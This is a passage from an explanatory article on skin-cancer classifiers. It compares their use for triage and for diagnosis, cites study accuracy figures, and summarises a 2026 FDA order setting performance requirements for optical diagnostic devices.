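A cue can be good enough for triage, which decides who should see a doctor, but not for diagnosing a particular lesion. Tschandl and colleagues tested their network on photographs of 596 lesions, which 93 high-risk people had taken themselves. It flagged 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer, with a specificity of 59.2%. Per lesion, its sensitivity was 81.1% and its specificity 88.3%. The sample contained no melanomas, so these figures don't measure how many melanomas the network would miss.

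The researchers counted a patient as flagged if any one image scored above the cut-off. A patient with cancer could therefore count as detected because of a different, harmless lesion. This matters less in triage if the doctor then examines all of the patient's skin. Sun damage is a reasonable cue for this kind of triage because it identifies people at risk. It is much less useful for choosing which of two neighbouring moles to remove, because the skin around them is nearly the same.

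Triage can therefore allow more patient cues, including some that doctors can't see. But it needs stricter tests of stability, because a patient whom the classifier wrongly clears may go unexamined. A specialist who uses a classifier to help diagnose a lesion can catch some of its mistakes, and named cues outlined on the image make this easier. For this use, the classifier's probability should depend mainly on features of the lesion, with age and other patient cues shown separately.

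### What medical-device rules require

US rules for these devices do not prescribe clinical cues. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026), an FDA order that took effect in April 2026, covers software that helps skin cancer specialists by analysing "optical or other physical properties of a skin lesion". Some commenters on the draft wanted devices to use dermoscopic images, but the FDA replied that existing devices use other inputs. Nevisense, for example, measures electrical impedance (how strongly the skin resists an alternating current), a property with no counterpart in the dermoscopy rules.

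The order regulates performance instead. Manufacturers must show that doctors are more accurate with the device than without it. The device alone must detect at least 90% of lesions with high metastatic potential (those likely to spread), unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure. The classifier in the example of shared errors, with 80% sensitivity, would fall short. Manufacturers must also test the device with the equipment it will be used with, analyse its results by age, body site and skin type, and describe the patients whose data they used to develop it.

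Requiring tests to show that doctors do better with the device than without it favours classifiers that correct doctors' mistakes, whatever cues those classifiers use. But these tests could miss a classifier's reliance on an accidental cue if the cue is as common in the test clinics as in the training images. The network that gave higher melanoma scores to inked skin already had approval as a medical device in Europe. The FDA can require manufacturers to monitor a device after it goes on sale, which gives another chance to find such problems.

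The order does not cover general screening or triage, for which the FDA wants more evidence. A separate FDA category covers AI devices that analyse an optical signal from the skin and give a clinician additional information, but these devices may not make a diagnosis alone. A US federal regulation for radiology software requires manufacturers to describe an algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. A similar rule for skin classifiers could also require the results of ink and tint tests, while leaving manufacturers free to use cues that dermatologists have not named.
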